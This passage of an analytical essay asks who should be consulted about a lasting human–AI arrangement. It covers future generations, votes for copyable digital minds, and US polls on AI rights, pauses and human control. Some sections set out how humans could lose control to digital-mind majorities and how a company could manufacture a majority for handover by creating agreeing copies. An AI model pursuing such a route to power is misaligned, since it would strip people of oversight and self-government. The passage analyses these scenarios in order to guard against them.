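In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Iñigo González-Ricoy describes three ways around this objection. A court or international body might accept someone to represent future people, today's young people might stand in for the unborn, whose interests they share, or an independent expert might act as future people would. But he takes seriously Anja Karnein's worry that such representatives will find it convenient to further their own agendas, since the people they speak for can't contradict them. The worry applies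 to AI companies as well as activists, because a company that wanted handover could claim that our descendants will be grateful for it.

Tännsjö's own solution is to deny that we affect distant generations at all. He relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that a major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so that after three centuries nobody alive would have been born under the alternative. A woman born under AI rule in 2400 would not have existed without the handover, so if her life was worth living, she could not complain that the handover had made her worse off. Tännsjö still thinks a choice can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, and that voters deciding about the far future should look for the morally right answer instead of expressing their interests.

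Even if this is correct, it leaves out our children, our grandchildren and perhaps another generation or two, as Tännsjö accepts. González-Ricoy also mentions the alternative of assigning rights to future persons as a type, whoever they turn out to be. That seems more convincing for political standing than for welfare. Whoever is alive in 2400 will have a ruler she cannot remove, and she can object to this without claiming that she would otherwise have had a better life.

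### Votes for guardian angels

In *Democratic Representation of Future Generations and Population Ethics*, a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Arrhenius works out what would follow if we could find perfect proxies for future people. He imagines that every possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person. He then makes six assumptions.

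1. Everyone able to vote has a vote weighted by her stake in the decision.
2. A guardian angel votes for each future person, and for each present person who cannot vote adequately, with a weight equal to that person's stake.
3. A person's stake is the size of the difference between her interests in the two options, on a scale that allows comparison between people.
4. If she exists in only one option, her stake is the value of her interests in that option.
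5. People who vote for themselves choose the option that is best for them.
6. For each pair of options, the one with more weighted votes ranks higher.

If interests are a matter of welfare, the resulting ranking matches Total Utilitarianism, the view that one future is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Let *w*(A) and *w*(B) be a person's welfare in futures A and B, counted as zero in a future where she does not exist. She or her guardian adds *w*(A) − *w*(B) to A's lead over B. A's lead, summed over everyone, is therefore total welfare in A minus total welfare in B.

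Suppose future A adds 10 billion people with excellent lives (welfare 80), and future B adds 1,000 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living (welfare 1). Each of the 8 billion people alive now would be 20 units worse off under B.

| Group | Number of people | Stake of each | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 8 billion | 20 | 160 billion for A |
| People who would exist only in A | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion for A |
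| People who would exist only in B | 1,000 billion | 1 | 1,000 billion for B |

B wins by 1,000 billion to 960 billion, although every living person votes against it. Weighting the votes by stakes helps A, since B would win by 1,000 billion to 18 billion if each person had one vote. But under any such weighting, B still wins if its population is large enough. This is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

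Arrhenius leaves open what this shows. It could reveal a flaw in representing future people this way, because they would sometimes leave everyone alive without influence. It could also be a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, since democratic ideas help support it. Tännsjö had already noticed the connection and, as a total utilitarian, has no objection in principle, but he thinks the construction is too fanciful to be a model of democracy.

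The democratic case looks weak, because the guardians exercise no judgement and anyone who knew all the stakes could add them up without consulting anyone. Replacing welfare with another measure of interests would not help much, because Arrhenius expects a similar result for any quantity we can measure and compare in the same way. Giving future people a different kind of influence might help, such as a veto over certain harms or a right to have someone speak for them, but he says we still need a theory of which kind suits which case.

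### If existing is neither better nor worse

The derivation also assumes that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Many philosophers deny this because they think someone who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. If they are right, a person who would live only under B loses nothing when A wins, because she never exists. Her guardian then has no reason to prefer either future, and only people who exist in both have a stake. In the example, these are the 8 billion people alive now, and A wins by 160 billion to zero.

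This leaves most future people without influence, since nearly all of them owe their existence to some choice. Arrhenius expects that present people would then "rule the world". The consequences can be worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose option B would fill the future with 1,000 billion miserable lives and make each present person one unit better off. The guardians of those miserable people would have no stake in the choice, so B would win by 8 billion to nothing.

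The claim that trillions of future people outvote today's survey respondents assumes that possible people have a stake in coming into existence, which is still disputed. On that assumption, their numbers can outweigh any poll, especially if they include digital minds. Without it, the poll result stands even when the option it favors would make future people miserable. Neither conclusion is a good guide to how much a survey of living people should count.

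### Trustees of the power to decide

*Representing Future Generations* (Thompson 2010) offers a way to protect future people without estimating their welfare. Thompson thinks democracies suffer from "presentism", a bias in their laws towards the living. Politicians answer to existing citizens, hold office for a few years and want results before they leave. A survey has the same bias because it samples only people who already exist.

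His remedy is for present people to act as trustees of the democratic process. They should try to ensure that later citizens can still make informed collective decisions and hold officials to account. In the less demanding version, each generation must leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. In the more demanding version, it must give later generations as much control as it can without reducing its own.

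We can follow this principle without knowing who will be born or what they will want. Thompson treats our ignorance as a reason for it, because people whose needs we cannot predict will have to work out those needs together. In *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, Fritsch reaches a similar position from the idea that people in a democracy take turns ruling and being ruled, which would entitle future generations to a fair turn.

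Handover fails both versions of Thompson's test. A ban on superintelligence passes if later generations can repeal it, and permanent human control passes unless a small group monopolises it. Shared rule is harder to classify because humans would keep some decisions and lose others. Even if every living person took part in a survey and a majority chose handover, one could still object on behalf of future people. Whether a majority may ever bind later majorities needs a fuller argument.

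Trusteeship also has drawbacks. It would rule out handover even if AI rule made later people much happier, and they might wish we had been less careful about their political power. It also cannot choose between futures A and B if both are democracies, because it includes no principle about how many people should exist. Still, it fits the irreversible part of the decision better than the guardian angels do, because judging which powers an arrangement removes is easier than estimating the welfare of 1,000 billion people.

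### What governments have tried

Thompson opposes reserving seats in parliament for future people because any number of seats would be arbitrary and people alive today would have to elect the members. One proposal would have supporters of environmental groups elect them, which would give those supporters two votes and everyone else one. He prefers an independent commission or a citizens' assembly that could suspend a law while a court reviewed it, or require the government to publish a "posterity impact statement" on how its plans would affect future people's power to decide.

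González-Ricoy lists Finland, Wales, Singapore and Uruguay among the places that have tried institutions for future generations, and notes that the European Commission's president has appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness. He gives no results for any of them. He does report that democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children. That is mildly encouraging about ordinary democracy, though the correlation could partly reflect wealth, and it doesn't show that special representatives work. Thompson reports that United Nations member states had blocked every formal proposal for a guardian of future generations by the time he wrote.

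The most detailed trial he describes is the citizens' assembly in British Columbia, where people chosen more or less at random spent nine months considering a new electoral system. By all accounts, almost every member mastered the subject and put the province's long-term good ahead of local concerns. Their recommendation then went to a referendum. Nobody asked them to speak for future generations, so the trial shows only that ordinary people can think about the long term when given months to do it.

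Some researchers have suggested that the living electorate as a whole could represent future people, but respondents in surveys that Thompson cites cared less about saving lives in the future than about saving lives today. Later studies traced at least some of that gap to how researchers had framed the questions. A poll also gives respondents a few minutes to answer, and *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?* (Smith 2021) argues that people's views on future generations depend heavily on the setting in which they express them.

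A pollster could use this by asking respondents, for example, which arrangement they want for their own lifetimes and, in a separate question, which powers people in 2150 should still have. The answers to the second question would still be the opinions of living people. Reporting young adults' answers separately would also help, since they will live with the arrangement longest. Giving their answers extra weight would be more contentious. In another paper in Bowman's volume, Axel Gosseries examines the case for giving old people's votes less weight and concludes that the main arguments face serious objections.

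## Who should be asked: digital minds that the decision would create

Handover would probably create a great many digital minds, and they would live under AI rule without having had a part in choosing it. The all-affected principle seems to give them the same claim to a say as people born in 2150. But digital minds differ from unborn humans in ways that make this claim harder to assess and much easier to abuse.

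A child born in 2150 will have interests, but philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system can have any. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard account, on which a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer, so an AI system would at least have to be conscious to have moral status. Some theorists think only living things can be conscious, which would rule out AI systems. Others think consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, in which case an accurate enough emulation of a human brain could be as conscious as the original.

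Digital minds can also multiply much faster than people. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program almost at once, while a human population usually takes decades to double. And developers can choose what a digital mind wants. They might build one that reliably holds whatever view they prefer, whereas parents often fail to pass on their politics.

### Copies and votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined many of the consequences of creating digital minds. They point out that if digital minds became a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including over property rights and welfare payments.

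Suppose all 8 billion humans vote on an arrangement, with 5.6 billion (70%) against and 2.4 billion in favour. A company that wants the arrangement then builds 3.2 billion copies of a mind designed to favour it, and each copy gets a vote. The two sides are now tied, and one more copy would give the arrangement a majority. If the company started with a million copies and doubled them every month, it would have enough within a year. In general, a tie takes (2*s* − 1) × *N* copies, where *N* is the number of humans and *s* is the share of them who are opposed. If all 8 billion humans were opposed, a tie would take 8 billion copies.

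A poll would have the same problem. A random sample of 1,000 from the combined population would contain about 286 copies and show an even split. The pollster could report human and digital answers separately to show where the support came from, but a government counting votes would still have to decide whose votes to add together.

How much the copies should count depends on why majorities count. If majorities matter because many independent judgements tend to be right, 3.2 billion identical minds with the same evidence add roughly one judgement. It is harder to answer the argument that equality requires counting each copy that has interests, because each must live under the result. Identical twins, for example, each keep their vote even when they agree.

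Weighting votes by stakes, as the guardian angels in Arrhenius's example did, could make things worse. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. If a person's stake grows with the amount of life she experiences, 3.2 million minds that each lived a thousand subjective years per calendar year could outweigh as many humans as the 3.2 billion copies did. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so collectively. The distinction matters for voting rules because giving each mind one vote stops a fast thinker from outweighing a human but doesn't stop copies from doing so collectively.

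### Rules against manufactured majorities

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept for humans who had the same abilities as digital minds. They think governments would limit reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

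One of their proposals is that a creator should share her vote with her copies, so if a woman made 999 copies of herself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. A broader version would give one vote to each lineage, meaning all the minds copied from one original. The 3.2 billion copies would then have a single vote, and the arrangement would lose heavily. But the company could retrain each copy slightly and claim 3.2 billion lineages, so some official would have to decide how different two minds must be to count as separate. Copies also grow apart. After forty years of separate lives, two might have less in common than sisters do, and it would be hard to justify making them share a vote. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the pair's later work for adapting human-rights ideas to a world they will not fit, and "one person" may be one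 of those ideas.

That later work, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), is a list of tentative claims. One is that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Under a quota of 80 million new digital voters a year, equal to 1% of humanity, the company would need forty years to produce its tie. But enforcing a quota would mean inspecting privately owned computers, which the *Propositions* accept, and one country that ignored the quota could make it ineffective everywhere.

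They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. This would probably work, but it penalises a mind for what its maker did. It is also in tension with another of their principles, that two beings alike in function and experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. They reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment.

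Another approach is to set limits on voting before anyone creates the minds. A government could restrict a referendum to those who existed on a certain date, preferably a date before it announced the vote. Or a constitution could give digital minds a fixed share of all votes, whatever their number. With 20% of the votes, a united digital bloc could not overturn a 70–30 human majority, because 56% of all votes would still be against it. The bloc would need about 29% to tie. Any share would be arbitrary, though, and makers could still compete to fill the bloc with minds that agreed with them.

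Proxies avoid the problem of numbers. The *Propositions* recommend that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent digital minds' interests, with more independence over time and eventually government regulation. At first the representative would work for the company whose products she was supposed to protect, which is a serious conflict of interest. Digital minds have one advantage over distant generations here, because once they exist they may be able to contradict their proxy, unless their makers have designed them not to.

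The remaining option is to protect their basic interests without giving them a vote, as most societies do for children. A law against making digital minds suffer would not let anyone win an election by copying them, but they would depend on voters not to repeal it. Some protections would also require limits on creating digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom show that if digital minds had an equal claim to a universal basic income, rapid copying would force the payment below what a human needs to survive.

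Protecting digital minds without giving them votes looks like the best starting point, because it deals with the most serious harm and leaves open whether they should get votes. This position becomes harder to defend if digital minds turn out to be as capable as human adults and ask for a vote.

### Minds built to agree

Suppose a company builds a mind that is happy to serve, owns nothing and does not object if its owner switches it off. Lucius Caviola, who has written about how people may treat digital minds, calls such systems "willing digital servants". If a pollster asked one whether it approved of its situation, it would sincerely answer yes.

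This approval cannot justify the decision to create the mind. The company could have built a mind that hated servitude, so its approval mainly reflects what the company wanted. Approval is evidence that a situation is good for someone only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If the designers made approval certain either way, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the situation is good for the mind. Humans also adjust their wants to their circumstances, but nobody specified those wants in advance to obtain their agreement.

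Bostrom and Shulman accept much of this. They think consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly when its makers engineered the consent, or when one unusually compliant mind copies itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They also think makers should try not to build a mind that will probably lead a wretched life, even if it would be glad to exist. But they don't think giving AI systems particular motives is generally wrong, and they want any AI that can judge its own existence to be likely to approve of it. On this view, makers should aim for an AI's approval but cannot treat it as proof that the AI's life is good.

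Their earlier paper considers creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property. To the objection that this resembles engineering a child's character, Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and that a well-designed mind need not have suppressed wishes that conflict with the ones it was given. These replies reasonably address the worry about the mind's own welfare, but they do not make its vote independent. A majority built to protect human privileges might keep humans safe, but it is as manufactured as one built to abolish those privileges. Minds built to demand freedom are manufactured too, so a company could not cite their demands as support for handover.

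### Whether humans may decide alone

Nobody has good evidence that any AI system has interests, which is an adequate reason not to give today's chatbots a vote. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a science still dominated by uncertainty, and Fernandez and colleagues think current systems are probably not conscious. This is a weaker reason to ignore the digital minds that might live under a lasting arrangement, because some of them may be very different from today's systems. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), Sebo and Long argue that by 2030 we should acknowledge a duty to give AI systems moral consideration, because the probability that they are conscious will not be negligible. That would mean taking their possible interests into account, as parliaments do for infants, but not necessarily letting them vote.

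Existing people may also have a special standing that possible minds lack. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, and that humans might claim a similar right to favour their own kind. But they warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and add that we may have closer social ties to an AI that works beside us than to a stranger on another continent. The argument for favouring humans is more convincing before a digital mind exists than afterwards. If nobody makes the mind, there is nobody to wrong, so humans may well be entitled to decide alone whether to make it. Once it exists and can suffer, humans cannot easily justify disregarding its suffering because they were here first.

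The risk of permanently losing control is a better reason to withhold votes. If humans wrongly exclude digital minds, they can admit them later, but if they wrongly include billions of them, the new majority may refuse to give up its power. Delay could still do great harm. Fernandez and colleagues compare four possible futures, which differ in whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They think the worst future is one where society wrongly believes the systems are not conscious, because people could then inflict suffering on an unprecedented scale. The second worst is one where society wrongly believes the systems are conscious, because humans could give up power and resources to machines that feel nothing. This ranking is a qualitative judgement, and it concerns beliefs about consciousness, so it does not count directly against withholding votes. A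 society could reduce both risks by protecting minds that might suffer while keeping them out of the electorate.

Shulman and Bostrom think a generous compromise is possible, at least over resources. Suppose digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds could be so much richer than ours. These percentages are illustrative and measure only wealth. Someone who objects to a ruler she cannot remove might not accept more money as compensation. Shulman and Bostrom also acknowledge that such a bargain would be harder to keep stable than to describe.

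### Giving power away by degrees

Caviola argues that humans could lose control without anyone seizing it. His scenario starts with digital minds that want to run their own lives. Companies might build them because customers think a companion without its own will feels inauthentic, or because grieving people want a faithful copy of someone they have lost. Other people might want to upload their own minds, or might think it wrong to create willing servants. As these minds became more convincing, people might see them as beings with moral claims and voluntarily grant them pay, property and eventually votes. The minds could then outnumber human voters, and some might become far richer than humans. Because they would need fewer resources to live well, they might see humans as wasteful, even if they shared human values.

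Caviola calls this highly uncertain, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. Competition between copies could keep their wages close to the cost of running them, which would stop most of them from growing rich. Voters might also see the danger and refuse. In a survey by Caviola and Saad, experts predicted that within a decade of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and about a third would support broader civil rights.

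Still, his scenario shows a weakness in relying on a series of polls. A majority might approve of paying digital minds for their work, then of letting them own property, then of letting long-resident ones vote, without ever approving of handover. Someone who cited the three results as a mandate for AI rule would be attributing to respondents a choice that no pollster had asked them to make.

Caviola tentatively suggests separate jurisdictions, in which humans would govern Earth and digital minds would govern themselves elsewhere. Each group could visit and trade with the other, but digital minds would not vote in human territory. This would remove the incentive to create digital minds for their votes, as long as the more powerful side kept respecting the border.

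### Surveys on AI sentience and rights

Most Americans oppose legal rights for AI when asked in general terms. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for the news service The Center Square from 1 to 4 June 2026. According to The Lion's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were unsure. Support was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, but reached 21% among respondents aged 18 to 29 and 24% among Black respondents.

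The nationally representative US survey Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) produced much higher figures in 2023, when 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI and 71% agreed that it deserves respect. AIMS collected 3,500 responses across one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Its respondents were told to assume the AI was sentient, so the gap between 38% and 11% does not show that support collapsed. The 2026 poll also combined two issues. Someone who wants humans to control AI but would also ban cruelty to it had no suitable answer and may well have chosen "tool".

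Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 such users. As a middle option, 38% favoured limited rights for very advanced AI, such as protections and obligations, while 8% favoured eventual human-like rights, 34% favoured none and 20% were unsure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, and people who confide in a chatbot may feel more warmly towards AI than other adults, so these figures do not describe the country. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether an AI system "will ever need" protections similar to human rights, which calls for a prediction about AI as much as a preference.

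About one in five US adults in AIMS thought some AI systems were already sentient. *AI and Consciousness* also cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most American participants allowed some possibility that large language models are conscious. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 5% would be in Colombatto and Fleming's majority but not in the AIMS fifth. Both results help predict what the public might demand on behalf of AI systems, but neither is evidence that those systems are conscious.

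Attitudes toward AI have moved in different directions as it has improved. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023. TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?* reports that the later group was more confident that human-level AI is possible and more opposed to giving it the same rights as humans. Google closed its survey service between the two surveys, so the researchers switched platforms, and the switch may account for some of the change. AIMS found that moral concern for AI increased over the same period. Both findings could be right, because a person can become more worried about cruelty to AI and less willing to treat it as an equal. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute also ran AIMS in 2024 and 2025. Those later surveys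 may help to separate the two trends.

People can support legal rights for digital minds without wanting them to vote. Companies, for example, are legal persons but do not vote in national elections. To find out whether the public would admit digital minds to the electorate, a pollster would have to ask about protection, property and votes separately, and tell respondents whether to assume that the minds are conscious and can be copied.

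## Testing whether the answers are informed and stable

If a pollster asked separately whether digital minds should be protected, own property and vote, nearly everyone would answer each question. Some answers would reflect opinions that people held before the interview and would repeat a month later. Others would be nonattitudes, meaning survey answers with no settled opinion behind them. A majority made up largely of nonattitudes has little authority under any of the arguments for majority rule, because it contains hardly any judgement to respect or pool.

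### Opinions about a law that never existed

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati showed in 1980 that some survey respondents will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. They asked local residents whether the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed, and about a third took a side. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the subject, the share who gave one fell to about a tenth or less. The Washington Post asked about the same fictitious act in 1995, and 43% of respondents gave an opinion.

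Many of these people seem to have applied a general feeling, such as distrust of government, to the name they had just heard, so they were not necessarily bluffing. A question about whether AI systems should share in government could likewise measure what people think of technology companies. Two easy precautions are to ask first whether someone has an opinion and to offer "don't know" as an answer. *Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (qfrerichs, 2019), reports that 38–40% of respondents in an early survey by the Center for the Governance of AI had no opinion on AI development or were neutral, even after reading some information about it.

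The political scientist Philip Converse found a less obvious sign of nonattitudes in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in 1964 that on a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the link. Converse inferred that less than a fifth of the public had fixed opinions on this question, and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

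Later researchers disputed that reading. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions cause much of the instability, because someone with a steady view may not know where it belongs on a badly drawn scale. John Zaller proposed that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. A man who fears for his job and hopes for a cancer cure, but has never weighed the two against each other, might favour a pause on Monday and oppose it on Thursday, depending on the news. Better wording would fix the problem Achen describes, but fixing the one Zaller describes takes time and argument.

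### Steady totals and changing answers

A steady total doesn't show that individual opinions are firm, though pollsters often cite it as evidence that they are. Suppose 60% of respondents favour permanent human control in March, and 60% of the same people favour it in July. If each person's second answer were unrelated to the first, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% would say yes twice and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% would say no twice, so only 52% would give the same answer both times.

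Now suppose the pollster interviews the same 1,000 people both times and finds that 70% give matching answers.

| | Yes in July | No in July |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in March | 450 | 150 |
| No in March | 150 | 250 |

Three hundred people have switched, but the total has not moved because equal numbers switched each way. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38. A score of 1 would mean that everyone repeated their answer, and 0 that matches were no more common than expected by chance. Converse's thirteen in twenty gives a kappa of 0.30.

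These figures also may not show which side has more settled supporters. Converse's model assumes that some respondents have firm opinions and the rest guess afresh each time. If *f* is the share with firm opinions and guessers say yes with probability *g*, the share who give the same answer both times is *f* + (1 − *f*) × (*g*² + (1 − *g*)²). In each row below, 60% of respondents say yes each month and 70% give the same answer in both months.

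| How often guessers say yes | Respondents with firm opinions | Share of firm opinions that are yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 40% | 75% |
| 60% | about 38% | 60% |
| 70% | about 29% | 35% |

In the last row, the option wins with 60% even though most people with a firm opinion oppose it. This is realistic for questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, because people with no view tend to agree. In the first row, guessing makes the majority among people with firm opinions look smaller than it is. Interviewing people twice shows that many are guessing, but to learn what the rest think, a pollster also has to ask how sure people are or vary which answer counts as agreement.

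There is at least one good test of whether people's answers about AI are stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 US adults interviewed in February–March and again in June–July. The share of the full sample who expected AI's impact on the country over ten years to be negative was 42% in the first wave and 39% in the second, a change small enough to be chance. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. Many people therefore changed their answers, though far fewer than if they had been guessing. People's reports of how often they used AI, a matter of fact, correlated at about the same level, 0.66. The 0.64 excludes about 150 of the people interviewed twice, presumably because they were unsure at least once, so it slightly overstates how stable opinions were.

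A low correlation can also come from people changing their minds for good reason. The correlation was only 0.55 on the question about new data centres in the respondent's area, but opposition also rose from 49% to 61%. The people interviewed twice shifted about as much as the full samples, so something had persuaded them.

Respondents seem less sure about who should act than about whether anyone should. In the spring wave, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 1% were unsure. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were unsure. Some of that difference may come from how each question offered the "not sure" option. None of these questions covered handover or shared rule. Those arrangements are less familiar than data centres, so answers about them are probably even less stable.

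### The American polls of September 2026

In September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about slowing AI. At the time, current and former researchers at the AI companies were warning publicly that the technology could kill everyone. The polls had similar samples but offered different choices.

| Poll | Respondents | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
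| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Slowing or stopping AI, among other answers | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill in Congress | 68% support, 25% oppose |

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good, which is a judgement about an outcome and commits nobody to a law.

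Published accounts of the Politico question differ on what would be paused. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a pause on "AI development", while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own description, "more advanced AI models". The difference matters because many people might want to halt the next generation of models but still want engineers to keep improving today's medical software.

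The Data for Progress result, which Common Dreams reported, is the highest of the three and the hardest to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill a week earlier. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. A voter who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept both or refuse both. The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for the permanent ban alone, which is the part that concerns a lasting human–AI arrangement.

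CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also think the country must develop AI faster than China. Slowing down and staying ahead are compatible if China slows down too, but some respondents may have approved of both without weighing one against the other, a pattern Zaller described.

Under all of these wordings, more Americans want AI development restrained than want it to continue as it is. Polls about pace are consistent with this. YouGov (2026) found in May–June that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 22% thought the pace was about right. The figures were 64% and 27% in an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But the results do not consistently show that a majority wants AI stopped. The share who would stop it ranges from "very few" to about two-thirds, depending on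 what "stop" means and what other options respondents had.

### Changing the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested the effect of alternatives directly in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The Greek Courier (2026) reports a similar pair of questions from the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank.

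| Poll | Alternative to a ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Searchlight Institute | Regulation | 18% | 62% |
| Searchlight Institute | Unregulated development | 30% | 34% |

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the same ban changed by 42 points depending on whether the alternative was standards or no regulation. This does not suggest that respondents lacked real opinions. Someone who likes standards best and no regulation least should reject the ban when the alternative is standards and choose it when the alternative is no regulation. An accurate summary is that most voters want standards and many would accept a ban if they could not have them.

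The difference between the two polls on unregulated development is more troubling, since the pairings look alike. The AI Policy Institute's ban was explicitly temporary, but Searchlight's wording, as reported, was not. Searchlight also published its figures months earlier and surveyed a different population. Any of these could explain part of the gap, and separating them would take an experiment with both wordings in one survey. Wording very likely explains why Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% support for a pause a year before Politico found 48%. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and that it would last until stronger regulations were in place, and it mentioned no argument for continuing development.

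The AI Policy Institute also asked about government oversight in eight ways. The least popular version, in which the federal government would test the strongest models for threats to national security, drew 59% support. In the most popular, a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% picked standards. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version. This is good evidence that the preference for oversight isn't just an effect of phrasing, though the same organisation asked all eight questions in the same two days. The two options in the most popular version were also not equally attractive, since the standards would guard against bioweapons and AI escaping human control, while the alternative left responsibility for illegal activity with users.

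The most useful agreement between polls on human–AI arrangements is about human control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Both were agree-or-disagree questions, and people who guess on those tend to agree, which inflates the figures. But about 8 in 10 respondents in the AP-NORC poll rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important for the government, and 77% of voters in Noble Predictive Insights' June poll said AI should always be a tool under human control. The three pollsters got similar results even though they used different kinds of question. None of them asked what people would give up for control, such as faster medical progress, and the AI Policy Institute did not explain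 how anyone would guarantee the off switch.

Age patterns are much less reliable. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Annenberg found nearly the reverse: 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among the young, while YouGov found adults under 45 somewhat more content with the pace of AI. The surveys asked different questions and also recruited differently. Annenberg and AP-NORC select people at random for their panels, while the other two rely on volunteers. Anyone who wants to give special attention to young adults' answers should first check that the pattern appears in a random sample.

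### Fear without priority

Polls about extinction can look inconsistent when they offer different answers, because a headline figure depends on which answers it counts. Politico reported that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, combining 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, the total would be 37%, close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

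The low priority people give AI raises a different doubt. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and did not name AI. By subtraction, about 2% expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

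Respondents may have answered "likely" as a passing thought, unconnected to anything else they believed. But they could also sincerely expect disaster and think no politician can prevent it, or be too worried about rent to put anything else first. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until it affects them personally. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how strongly voters would react once it happened. If he is right, an official should not dismiss the 27% because it has so little effect on priorities today, though she should also hesitate to treat it as 27% of the country demanding action.

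### How a deliberative poll works

The polls above record what people think after little or no discussion. A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is meant to measure what they would think after learning about an issue and debating it. A typical one runs as follows.

1. Researchers draw a random sample and put a questionnaire to its members before anyone has briefed them.
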